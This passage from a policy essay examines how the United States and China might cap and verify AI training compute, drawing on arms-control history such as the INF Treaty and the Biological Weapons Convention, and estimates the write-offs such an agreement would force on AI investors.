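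Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. It would keep a register of the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits, since 16 such chips need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, so the register would depend heavily on honest domestic authorities.

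The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, lets developers spread training over many sites, or improves AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would keep the registers and propose changes, which either government could veto. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could order up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, and the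 others would promise not to treat this as aggression.

This part of the draft is weak because, with two members and a consensus rule, either China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites and apparently also a finding against itself. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the suspected country no right to refuse such an inspection, although no country has yet demanded one. A refusal under MIRI's draft would at least be suspicious, but the accuser could then do little except apply pressure itself and, in the end, use force. A nuclear-armed state is unlikely to accept an air strike on its data centres, even if it has signed a promise to do so.

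Scher and colleagues answer several other objections. One is that tracking researchers and centralising computers would help authoritarian governments. They reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. This will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is close, since others would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a danger they doubt. Another objection is that a country could expel the inspectors, keep its chips and start training at once. Destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen this breakout time to a decade or more, but it would also end many useful services, and Scher and colleagues believe good monitoring would give enough warning.

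They do not claim that either government is ready to sign, and they propose building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures. The aim has some public support. A 2026 version of the paper by Scher and colleagues cites a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

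### How a compute cap wears out

A fixed cap on training compute becomes weaker every year, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, after t years a cap of 10^25 FLOP permits capabilities that would have required 10^25 × r^t FLOP at the start.

| Years after signing | Threefold fall per year | Sixfold fall per year |
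|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^28 |

To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years at the threefold rate, or 4.6 × 10^22 at the sixfold rate. Writing such a number into a treaty is easier than checking it. Satellites can usually find the 10,000-chip site that a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP requires. But 1,000 chips can complete a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in about eleven days, and 100 chips in a container can do it in about three and a half months. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other controls do. Inspectors who track each known chip from the factory can continue to do so as the cap falls, though at greater expense.

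Scher and colleagues take the threefold annual rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which measured how efficiently language models had learned to predict text. The study's central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 6 at the slowest rate in that range and about 150 at the fastest. A sixfold annual rate is slightly faster than the fastest rate in the range.

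Even a precise average would not show sudden jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, as much as two ordinary years of progress. The rate could also change once a treaty was in force. A cap might slow the progress that erodes it, because some innovations show their full value only in very large training runs. AI systems that do AI research could speed that progress up. The study did not measure gains from further training of existing models or from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and those gains would erode the cap too.

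### Updating the cap

Domestic regulators also have to update compute thresholds, often in the other direction. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the act allows changes to this threshold but sets no formula for them, and cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. A regulator who wants to single out the largest models has to raise the threshold as models grow, whereas a government that wants to hold capability down has to lower it. Negotiators could therefore agree on "periodic review" while expecting the threshold to move in opposite directions.

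The default when the two governments disagree also matters. Under the MIRI draft, the director-general could tighten a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so either government could bring back the looser cap by withholding its consent. It would be safer for the cap to fall by an agreed factor each year unless both governments decide to hold it. They could start with a factor of three and have a joint technical team re-estimate the rate every six months, for example by measuring how much compute the best available methods need to reach a fixed score on an agreed set of tests. The team would not know about methods that a government kept secret, so its estimate would tend to be too low.

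A falling cap eventually reaches a level that nobody can check. A cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls fast enough to hold capability constant reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 years if it falls threefold a year, and after about 2.6 years if it falls sixfold. Below that level, a month-long training run fits in a building that satellites may miss. The parties should therefore expect a compute cap to work for only a few years, and agree at the start on what they will do after that.

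### Testing a proposed limit

An official can test a limit by planning the cheapest way to cheat on it and get what the agreement is meant to prevent, then asking what the other side would see and when. For example, a state could reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP in a month with 10,000 H100s, but the other side would probably notice the building. It could also get there in a year with about 800 H100s, in a building that attracts no attention. The cap is good enough if a model that arrives a year late brings no decisive advantage.

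The official should also work out how a country could compete without cheating, as both superpowers did by putting multiple warheads on single missiles. If a country can keep every promise and still get what its rival fears, the limit covers the wrong thing or has to be paired with another. A compute cap needs at least some restraint on research and on further training of existing models, which are harder to observe. Finally, the official has to ask what else inspectors would learn, and whether the country's own security services would accept that.

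Signs of trouble often appear during the negotiations. The two sides may argue over the number of inspections without having agreed on what an inspector may do, as happened in 1963. Or one side may ask to exempt exactly the thing it is about to deploy.

Governments can sign a ban that nobody can check, as they did with biological weapons, and one of them may then break it for years. An observable limit therefore looks necessary for keeping an agreement when cheating offers a large advantage, though not for signing one. When cheating offers little, as with the 1963 hotline, an observable limit is helpful but not necessary. Washington and Beijing have so far discussed only subjects that outsiders can barely observe, such as accidents and human control of military decisions. A register of data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be an easier first step than a training cap.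 Both governments can probably find most such sites already, so declaring them would reveal little, but a register alone would not slow AI development.

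## Checking compliance without trusting the other side

Once two governments have agreed on a limit, each needs to know whether the other is keeping it, in time to act. If a secret training run takes three months and the rival government notices after four, it is too late to stop the run. Detection and response together must take less than the cheat's breakout time, which in this example is three months.

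### Detection has to come before breakout

Nuclear inspectors have worked to a version of this standard since the 1970s. The IAEA aims for "timely detection" if a government diverts a "significant quantity" of civilian nuclear material to weapons. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. How quickly the IAEA aims to detect a diversion depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

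| Material | Time to turn it into a weapon | IAEA's detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | up to about a year | 1 year |

Even the IAEA's detection goal for plutonium metal falls short of the standard, because a state could finish a bomb weeks before inspectors were due to notice the loss.

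Negotiators can also lengthen breakout time instead of speeding up detection. Before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American officials estimated that Iran would need two to three months to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The deal cut Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock enough to raise the estimate to about a year.

Governments can also be slow to respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids calling out violations to protect the negotiating process. The Krasnoyarsk case offers some support. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near the city, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989. The delay did little harm because one radar did not decide the nuclear balance, but a six-year delay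 would defeat any limit on AI.

The number of chips a cheat could divert gives a rough breakout time for AI. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips need about 290 days for such a run. If inspectors take 60 days to detect the diversion and the other government takes 30 more to respond, the response comes about 200 days before the run would finish. But if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same capability threefold each year, breakout time falls to about 96 days after one year and 32 days after two, which is less than the 60 days inspectors need to detect the diversion.

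This estimate is much less reliable than the nuclear one. Physicists know how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a system that escapes human control. A state that cheats can also start from the best model the agreement permits, and further training may need only a small fraction of the compute used to train that model.

Breakout time could shrink suddenly if AI systems take over AI research. A better model can help build the next one, whereas a stock of enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich more. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, found good evidence of rapid progress towards automating this research, but much less evidence on how far automation would speed up AI development. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while independent measurements by Epoch AI showed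 no recent acceleration as of August. Negotiators can allow for such uncertainty by designing for a longer breakout time than they need. If they design for three years and the estimate is three times too long, they still have one year.

### Why inspection can be dangerous for the inspected

Faster detection usually requires closer inspection, which can expose military secrets. An inspector who searches a base for banned weapons, for example, also learns how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that their own government would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement.

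Their model turns the two requirements into a range. In each period, a state that cheats has a probability λ of completing its new weapon. If it does not complete the weapon, inspectors catch it with probability τ. The attempt costs k, and success leaves the cheat better off by G than punishment would. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the other side can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. With a discount factor of d, secret cheating does not pay when

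d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

As an invented example, suppose d = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1. Inspectors then need at least a 31 percent chance of detecting cheating in each period if λ is 0.2, and at least 91 percent if λ is 0.4. Suppose also that inspections able to catch more than 60 percent of violations would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. An agreement is then possible in the slower case (λ = 0.2), with a detection rate between 31 and 60 percent, but not in the faster one (λ = 0.4). A short breakout time is therefore doubly harmful, because it requires more intrusive inspection as well as leaving less time to respond.

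Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war if inspections had not endangered Saddam. That is a bold claim, since the war had several causes, but the case shows that a government may refuse inspectors even when it has nothing illegal to hide.

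A government may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty warned that inspections could reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A Chinese AI developer might object to inspectors for the same reason if it had fewer working chips than its rivals assume.

The danger is smaller where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. It should therefore be fairly easy to open a commercial data centre in Virginia to inspectors, but very hard to open one that serves an intelligence agency. The same inspection would also usually reveal more new information about China than about the United States, because the Chinese government keeps more secret.

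### How the INF Treaty limited what inspectors saw

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were mobile, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about radar and stealth technology.

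The final treaty confined inspectors to listed sites and allowed each side 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one factory in the other country. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Soviets watched one at Magna, Utah.

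The plant at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked similar. The American inspectors stayed outside the plant and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile, using a scanner that could show whether a missile was of the banned type. According to Coe and Vaynman, the scanner did not reveal the technical details of permitted missiles.

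By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could have hidden some violations but judged the verification arrangement good enough. The total ban made cheating easier to prove, since a single banned missile seen anywhere would have been a violation. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, long before the treaty collapsed.

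The agreement came about partly because of better procedures and partly because Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home can make arms control possible, because governments that had expected deception then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

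### The Joint Verification Experiment

A dispute over the accuracy of distant seismometers delayed the 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests. The Reagan administration said the readings could be wrong by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons, the treaty's limit, might have been anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. Many seismologists thought the instruments could be much more accurate once calibrated for the Soviet test site.

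The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* describes how engineers lower a cable into a shaft a few yards from the one that holds the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows how strong the explosion was. American officials claimed an accuracy of about 30 percent, which would narrow the range to roughly 115 to 195 kilotons. Moscow had objected to letting foreigners so close to its tests.

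In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried out their measurement methods on two real nuclear explosions. The first was in Nevada on 17 August (White House announcement, Reagan Library, 1988), and the second was at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured both explosions on site. No more than 45 visitors could be at a test site at once, and neither side could attach instruments to the other's nuclear device, according to *In 1988, Soviet and American inspectors swapped places* (2014), an article reposted by Strategic Study India.

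After the second test, the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive, though it had favoured the method all along. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* largely credits the experiment with the treaty's ratification in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that personal contact with American physicists had mattered more than the measuring techniques. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, two months before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never used CORRTEX there under the treaty.

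The two governments let their specialists test the method on a real explosion in each country before they relied on it in a treaty. Negotiators on AI could likewise test a verification method before relying on it in a treaty.

### A ban without verification: the Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, has no inspections. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects another of breaking that promise can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

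The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that it employed more than 30,000 people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the real cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

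Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. By then the programme had been running for about fifteen years. Satellite images had not revealed its size because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory look much the same from above. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

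Without inspections, honest members also had no way to prove that they were complying. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek and his colleagues believed that it was still making them in secret.

From 1995 to 2001, governments tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States then rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats but would put the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Washington thought the inspections would reveal both too little and too much. Including inspections from the start might not have stopped Biopreparat, since the Soviet Union could have refused to sign.

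### Six ways to check on AI

Specialists have proposed many methods for verifying an AI agreement. They fall roughly into six groups.

| Method | Claim it checks | What it discloses | Maturity in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and power-use monitoring | There is no large undeclared data centre | Only what the rival can see or steal anyway | Agencies already use the tools for other purposes | Says little about what a site is computing |
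| Chip accounting | All chips are where the register says | How many chips a country has, and where | Sales records exist, but no shared register | Chips sold before the register began |
| Data-centre inspection | The declared equipment is there, and nothing else | The site's layout and security | Could start at once | Counts machines but does not show their work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any claim, including about secret research | Whatever staff know, including unrelated secrets | Long used in other fields | Depends on people who can speak safely |
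| Network taps with recomputation | The computers did the work their owner declared | Coded records, and test results on a sample | Early pilots | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Guarantees built into chips | Chips stayed within an agreed rule | A total, or a yes or no | Some parts exist, the full system does not | Must resist physical attack by a state |

**Intelligence and power-use monitoring** can begin without an agreement. The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to track foreign computing power much as they track nuclear material, using satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and chip sales records. Inside a declared data centre, a power meter can also help distinguish training from inference, because the two draw electricity in different patterns. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a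 MIRI survey, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that power readings alone would be reliable against a state trying to mislead inspectors.

**Chip accounting** tracks chips from the factory onward. Scher and Thiergart prefer it to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Governments would declare their chips, inspectors would confirm the numbers, and cameras would show whether anyone removed chips later. A chip could also report its rough location by measuring how long signals take to reach known servers, but today's chips may not protect the secret key that makes the report credible.

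**Data-centre inspection** needs no new technology, only permission to enter. Inspectors can also check for physical restrictions on a site's use without seeing any code. For example, Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still answer customers' questions, which takes little data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange huge amounts.

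**Interviews and whistleblowers** can reveal things that no instrument measures, as Pasechnik did. Governments could set up interview and whistleblower programmes quickly, but Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider them too unreliable to be the only check on an agreement. They would also work less well in China, where an employee who exposes a secret state programme takes a much greater risk than in the United States.

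**Network taps with recomputation** let inspectors check what the computers have done. A tap copies the data that passes between machines, and a small device turns each portion into a short code. The code reveals nothing about the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different code. Inspectors then pick some of the declared tasks at random, and the owner hands over the real data for those tasks inside a sealed data centre that both sides have examined. A computer there checks that the data match the codes and runs the tasks again, and only the verdict leaves the building.

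If a fraction f of the work is illegal and inspectors check n random tasks, the chance that they find no illegal work is (1 − f)^n. After 300 clean checks, they can be 95 percent confident that f is below about 1 percent, and after 10,000, below about 0.03 percent. The number of checks they need depends on how much illegal work they can tolerate missing. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of the work over a year is still about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a large model, while 0.03 percent is about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. These figures cover only work that the taps record.

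**Guarantees built into chips** would use the hardware itself to show compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, in which a sealed enclosure holds an AI chip and a "guarantee processor" that monitors what goes in and out of the chip. This processor could, for instance, confirm that a model took less than an agreed amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. If anyone opened the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be public so that rival states can examine it.

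The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as by stopping a chip that missed a required update. Either the chip's owner or a group of states could have the power to change the rules. Governments would fight over that power, because if a country's chips needed foreign consent to keep running, a rival could disable them by withholding it. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims.

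### How close the methods are to working

Harack and colleagues, whose report appeared in July 2025, reached three main conclusions:

- Many AI agreements can be verified without speculative technology. Some need only existing hardware, and rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort.
- Some activities will remain very hard to verify for technical and political reasons, above all detailed rules for mobile weapons that use AI.
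- Governments can make later agreements easier by investing now in research and in policies that reduce the cost and security risks of verification.

They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve fast, armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work too. Their main proposal combines devices in each data centre's network with a neutral data centre for the checks. Devices outside the AI chips might take only months to develop and install, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. Nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could enter later without seeing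 it.

This optimism is conditional. Harack and colleagues rate rules for computation in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, and they say little will happen without political will. They are arguing about what engineers could build, and no government has tested the combined system.

Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion but put more emphasis on access. They think many agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon, provided that they let inspectors in, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Most of the less intrusive methods still need years of research. They think one version of flexHEG could be ready in under two years and then added to existing chips, which would avoid the wait for a new generation. Tests of a rival's model may also miss some of what it can do, because the science of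 such testing is young.

The Institute for Progress reports that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It proposes a consortium of government and industry, and a contest in which teams make mock agreements about small working clusters and win prizes for cheating without being caught. A single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million, so researchers would need shared equipment.

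Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots that began in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. The article gives no results from either pilot, so they do not yet show that the methods hold up against a determined state.

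### Combining imperfect methods

An agreement can rely on several weak methods at once. Suppose intelligence, chip accounting and interviews would catch a given violation with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one catches it is 0.79.

Real methods share blind spots. Suppose 30 percent of possible violations happen where none of the three methods can detect them, such as at a small site with unregistered chips and a few loyal staff. If the methods still catch 50, 40 and 30 percent of all violations, they must catch about 71, 57 and 43 percent of the detectable ones. All three then miss about 7 percent of detectable violations, so the overall chance of detection is 0.7 × 0.93, or about 65 percent. A state that knew about the blind spot would cheat there, and the chance of detection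 would fall to zero. Adding a fourth method with the same blind spot would barely help, but even a weak method that covers it could help a great deal.

More methods also produce more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly signals a violation in 5 percent of years, an honest government faces about a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the rival is cheating in a given year, an alarm has only about a 40 percent chance of being real. Inspectors therefore need a quick way to check an alarm before their government makes an accusation.

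### Can software progress and small sites defeat verification?

Sceptics argue that the parts of AI that verification covers matter less each year. New algorithms gradually weaken a compute cap, and satellites cannot detect them. Distributed training also lets many modest sites do the work of one large one. Scher and Thiergart, who favour verification, count both among its central difficulties and warn that inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centres.

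In the earlier example, if detection and response take 90 days, a limit of 10^26 FLOP holds only if no hidden site has more than about 32,000 H100s, which would need the full 90 days to finish the run. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that maximum shrinks to about 11,000 chips after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three. Satellites may miss sites of fewer than 10,000 chips, so they would stop being enough on their own soon after the first year.

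One reply is that a hidden site needs unregistered chips. If governments register new chips at the factory, a cheating state has to rely on old or smuggled ones, which wear out and become less competitive. Secret programmes also need skilled people, any of whom could reveal them. Harack and colleagues assumed both distributed training and fast algorithmic progress from the start and still found a workable system. Verification can also work without catching every violation, as long as it makes cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

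These replies are convincing for large programmes and for the first few years of an agreement. They are weaker against a state that sets aside chips before the register begins and gives them to a small, loyal team. They also do not answer the point about algorithms, because registering chips does not stop better algorithms from making each chip more dangerous. Harack and colleagues assume rapid algorithmic progress, so they extend checks to small data centres, which makes verification more expensive and more intrusive. The sceptics therefore have the better case against any agreement meant to hold AI at a fixed level indefinitely, but a much weaker one against a limit that delays AI development by a few years.

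AI systems might eventually carry out inspections. An AI inspector that both sides trusted could examine a developer's secrets, report only whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then have its memory erased. But each government would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and nobody yet knows how to verify that.

### What to require before signing

When cheating offers a large advantage, a lasting agreement seems to need both an observable limit and a way to detect violations. Detection does not always require inspections on the other side's territory, since satellites were enough to verify the 1972 limits on missile launchers. A limit on AI training probably would require them, because no outside observer can tell what a data centre is computing.

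Before signing such a limit, a negotiator should have:

- an estimate of breakout time that starts from the models and chips the agreement permits, and a date for revising it;
- detection and response times, measured in exercises, that together come to well under half of that estimate;
- a register of existing chips that inspectors have checked before the limit takes effect;
- at least one method that works without the rival's help and one that works inside its data centres, with different blind spots;
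- results from a joint trial at a working data centre in each country, in which specialists from both sides tried to cheat;
- written limits on what inspectors may see, which the negotiator's own security services have accepted for sites at home;
- a procedure for resolving unclear alarms, with a deadline shorter than breakout time.

A government that rejects a trial, or demands inspections it would not accept itself, is probably not ready for an agreement. As Iraq's behaviour shows, this does not prove that it plans to cheat. Asking which secrets it wants to protect may lead to a better procedure. The United States and China have not announced a joint trial of any of these methods. The Institute for Progress recommends that American officials use the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. They could start with a few racks of commercial chips in each country, which would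 not commit either government to a limit.

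## Writing off money already invested

An agreement that restricts AI chips and data centres makes some of them worth less. Their owners then face a write-off, which means accepting that an asset is worth less than their accounts record, or nothing. The hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have already spent are what economists call a sunk cost. That money is gone whether or not the two governments sign, so it should not affect the choice, even though opponents of a pause can point to it.

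Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a half-built data centre and needs another $10 billion to finish it. The $10 billion already spent should not affect whether it finishes. If the finished site would be worth $15 billion under an agreement, the company should finish it, because it would spend another $10 billion to get $15 billion, even though the project as a whole would lose $5 billion. If the site would be worth only $8 billion, the company should stop.

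Future losses do count, including the profit the site would have earned without an agreement, its workers' jobs, and any military or commercial advantage the country expected from it. Unpaid debt also counts because interest and repayments are still due. The borrower owes the same amount with or without an agreement, but if the agreement cuts its income, it may default, and the lender would then share the loss.

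### Why past spending still has a hold

People find it hard to ignore sunk costs. In an experiment published in 1985, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave a discount to randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. People who had paid full price saw about 4.1 plays on average over the first half of the season, and people with a discount saw about 3.3, although the tickets were equally good.

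Officials and executives have further reasons to continue a failing project. A minister who cancels a project admits that approving it was a mistake, while one who continues it can leave that admission to a successor. Britain's new government wanted to cancel the Concorde airliner in 1964, but its agreement with France had no exit clause, and lawyers warned that France could sue. Ministers were right to count the possible cost of a lawsuit because it lay in the future, but the money already spent on the design was no reason to continue.

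A company records a data centre at what it cost, less a yearly deduction for wear and ageing. If the site's value falls well below that figure, the company has to report the difference as a loss, even though no cash has left the business. Some loan contracts let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower's recorded assets fall too far, so the reported loss can leave the company short of cash.

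Owners also lobby. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva but failed to agree on limits for cruisers. Three American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against an agreement, as the public learned in 1929 when he sued them for more than $250,000 in unpaid fees. The talks might have failed even without him, because the British and American navies disagreed sharply about cruisers. AI developers have a similar interest today. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists the profit motive among the obstacles to a slowdown. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing share sales that could break records, although OpenAI has postponed its sale beyond this year while it works on safety.

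### How much money is at stake

The four largest American spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, expect to make $720 to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares their forecasts over the year:

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
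| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |

Some of this pays for warehouses and other ordinary business, but a "substantial majority" goes to AI infrastructure, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*.

Until recently these companies could pay for such spending from their income with plenty left over. In the first nine months of 2025, the cash from their operations exceeded their capital spending by $144.3 billion. In the same months of 2026 the margin was $1.3 billion, on spending of $496.7 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, but bought back none in 2026.

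Borrowing has grown as the margin has shrunk. The same four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, the Italian site LaC News24 reports in *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That equals 44 percent of the four companies' capital spending, but it is only a rough guide to how much of that spending they fund with debt. The figure includes Oracle's bonds but not its investments, and companies also borrow for other purposes. But it leaves out bank loans, leases, and the debts of firms that build data centres and rent them out. The AI developers look financially weaker than the big four. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most of these developers carry more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate.

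China's spending is smaller and harder to add up, because it passes through state funds, banks and provinces as well as companies. Bank of America estimated that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) in AI in 2025, more than half of it from government. Alibaba announced spending of 380 billion yuan over three years in February 2025, and a national fund for the chip industry had raised 344 billion yuan in 2024. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, though he gave no figures. An agreement that removed the same share of each country's hardware would therefore cost American owners far more than Chinese ones. In China, more of the loss would fall on the state, which paid for the chip industry largely to escape dependence on American suppliers and may not judge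 it by its profits.

Delay makes the write-off larger. Bank of America expects capital spending by the largest cloud companies to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24. Depreciating the 2026 purchases over five years would reduce their recorded value by about $146 billion during 2027, while the companies would add up to eight times that amount in new assets.

### A $40 billion data centre

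In a simple example, a company builds a data centre for $40 billion and spreads the cost evenly over five years, or $8 billion a year. After two years it has deducted $16 billion, and its accounts value the site at $24 billion. An agreement then forbids training there but allows inference, for which the site is worth $18 billion. The company writes down the difference of $6 billion. This is the only part of the investment that the agreement destroys, because the $16 billion had already been deducted.

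The result depends mainly on the permitted use. In the table below, the site would have been worth $30 billion without an agreement, and the owner still owes $16 billion on it. All the figures are invented.

| What the agreement permits | Value of the site | Write-down from $24 billion | Loss compared with no agreement | Left after repaying the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, and training below a cap | $26 billion | none | $4 billion | $10 billion |
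| Inference only | $18 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| Inference on half the chips | $9 billion | $15 billion | $21 billion | −$7 billion |
| No AI work, so the owner sells the building and its power connection | $4 billion | $20 billion | $26 billion | −$12 billion |

The company has to report the write-down, but it will lobby to avoid its total loss compared with having no agreement. Under the inference-only rule, that loss is twice the write-down. A government that budgets only for write-downs will underestimate the opposition.

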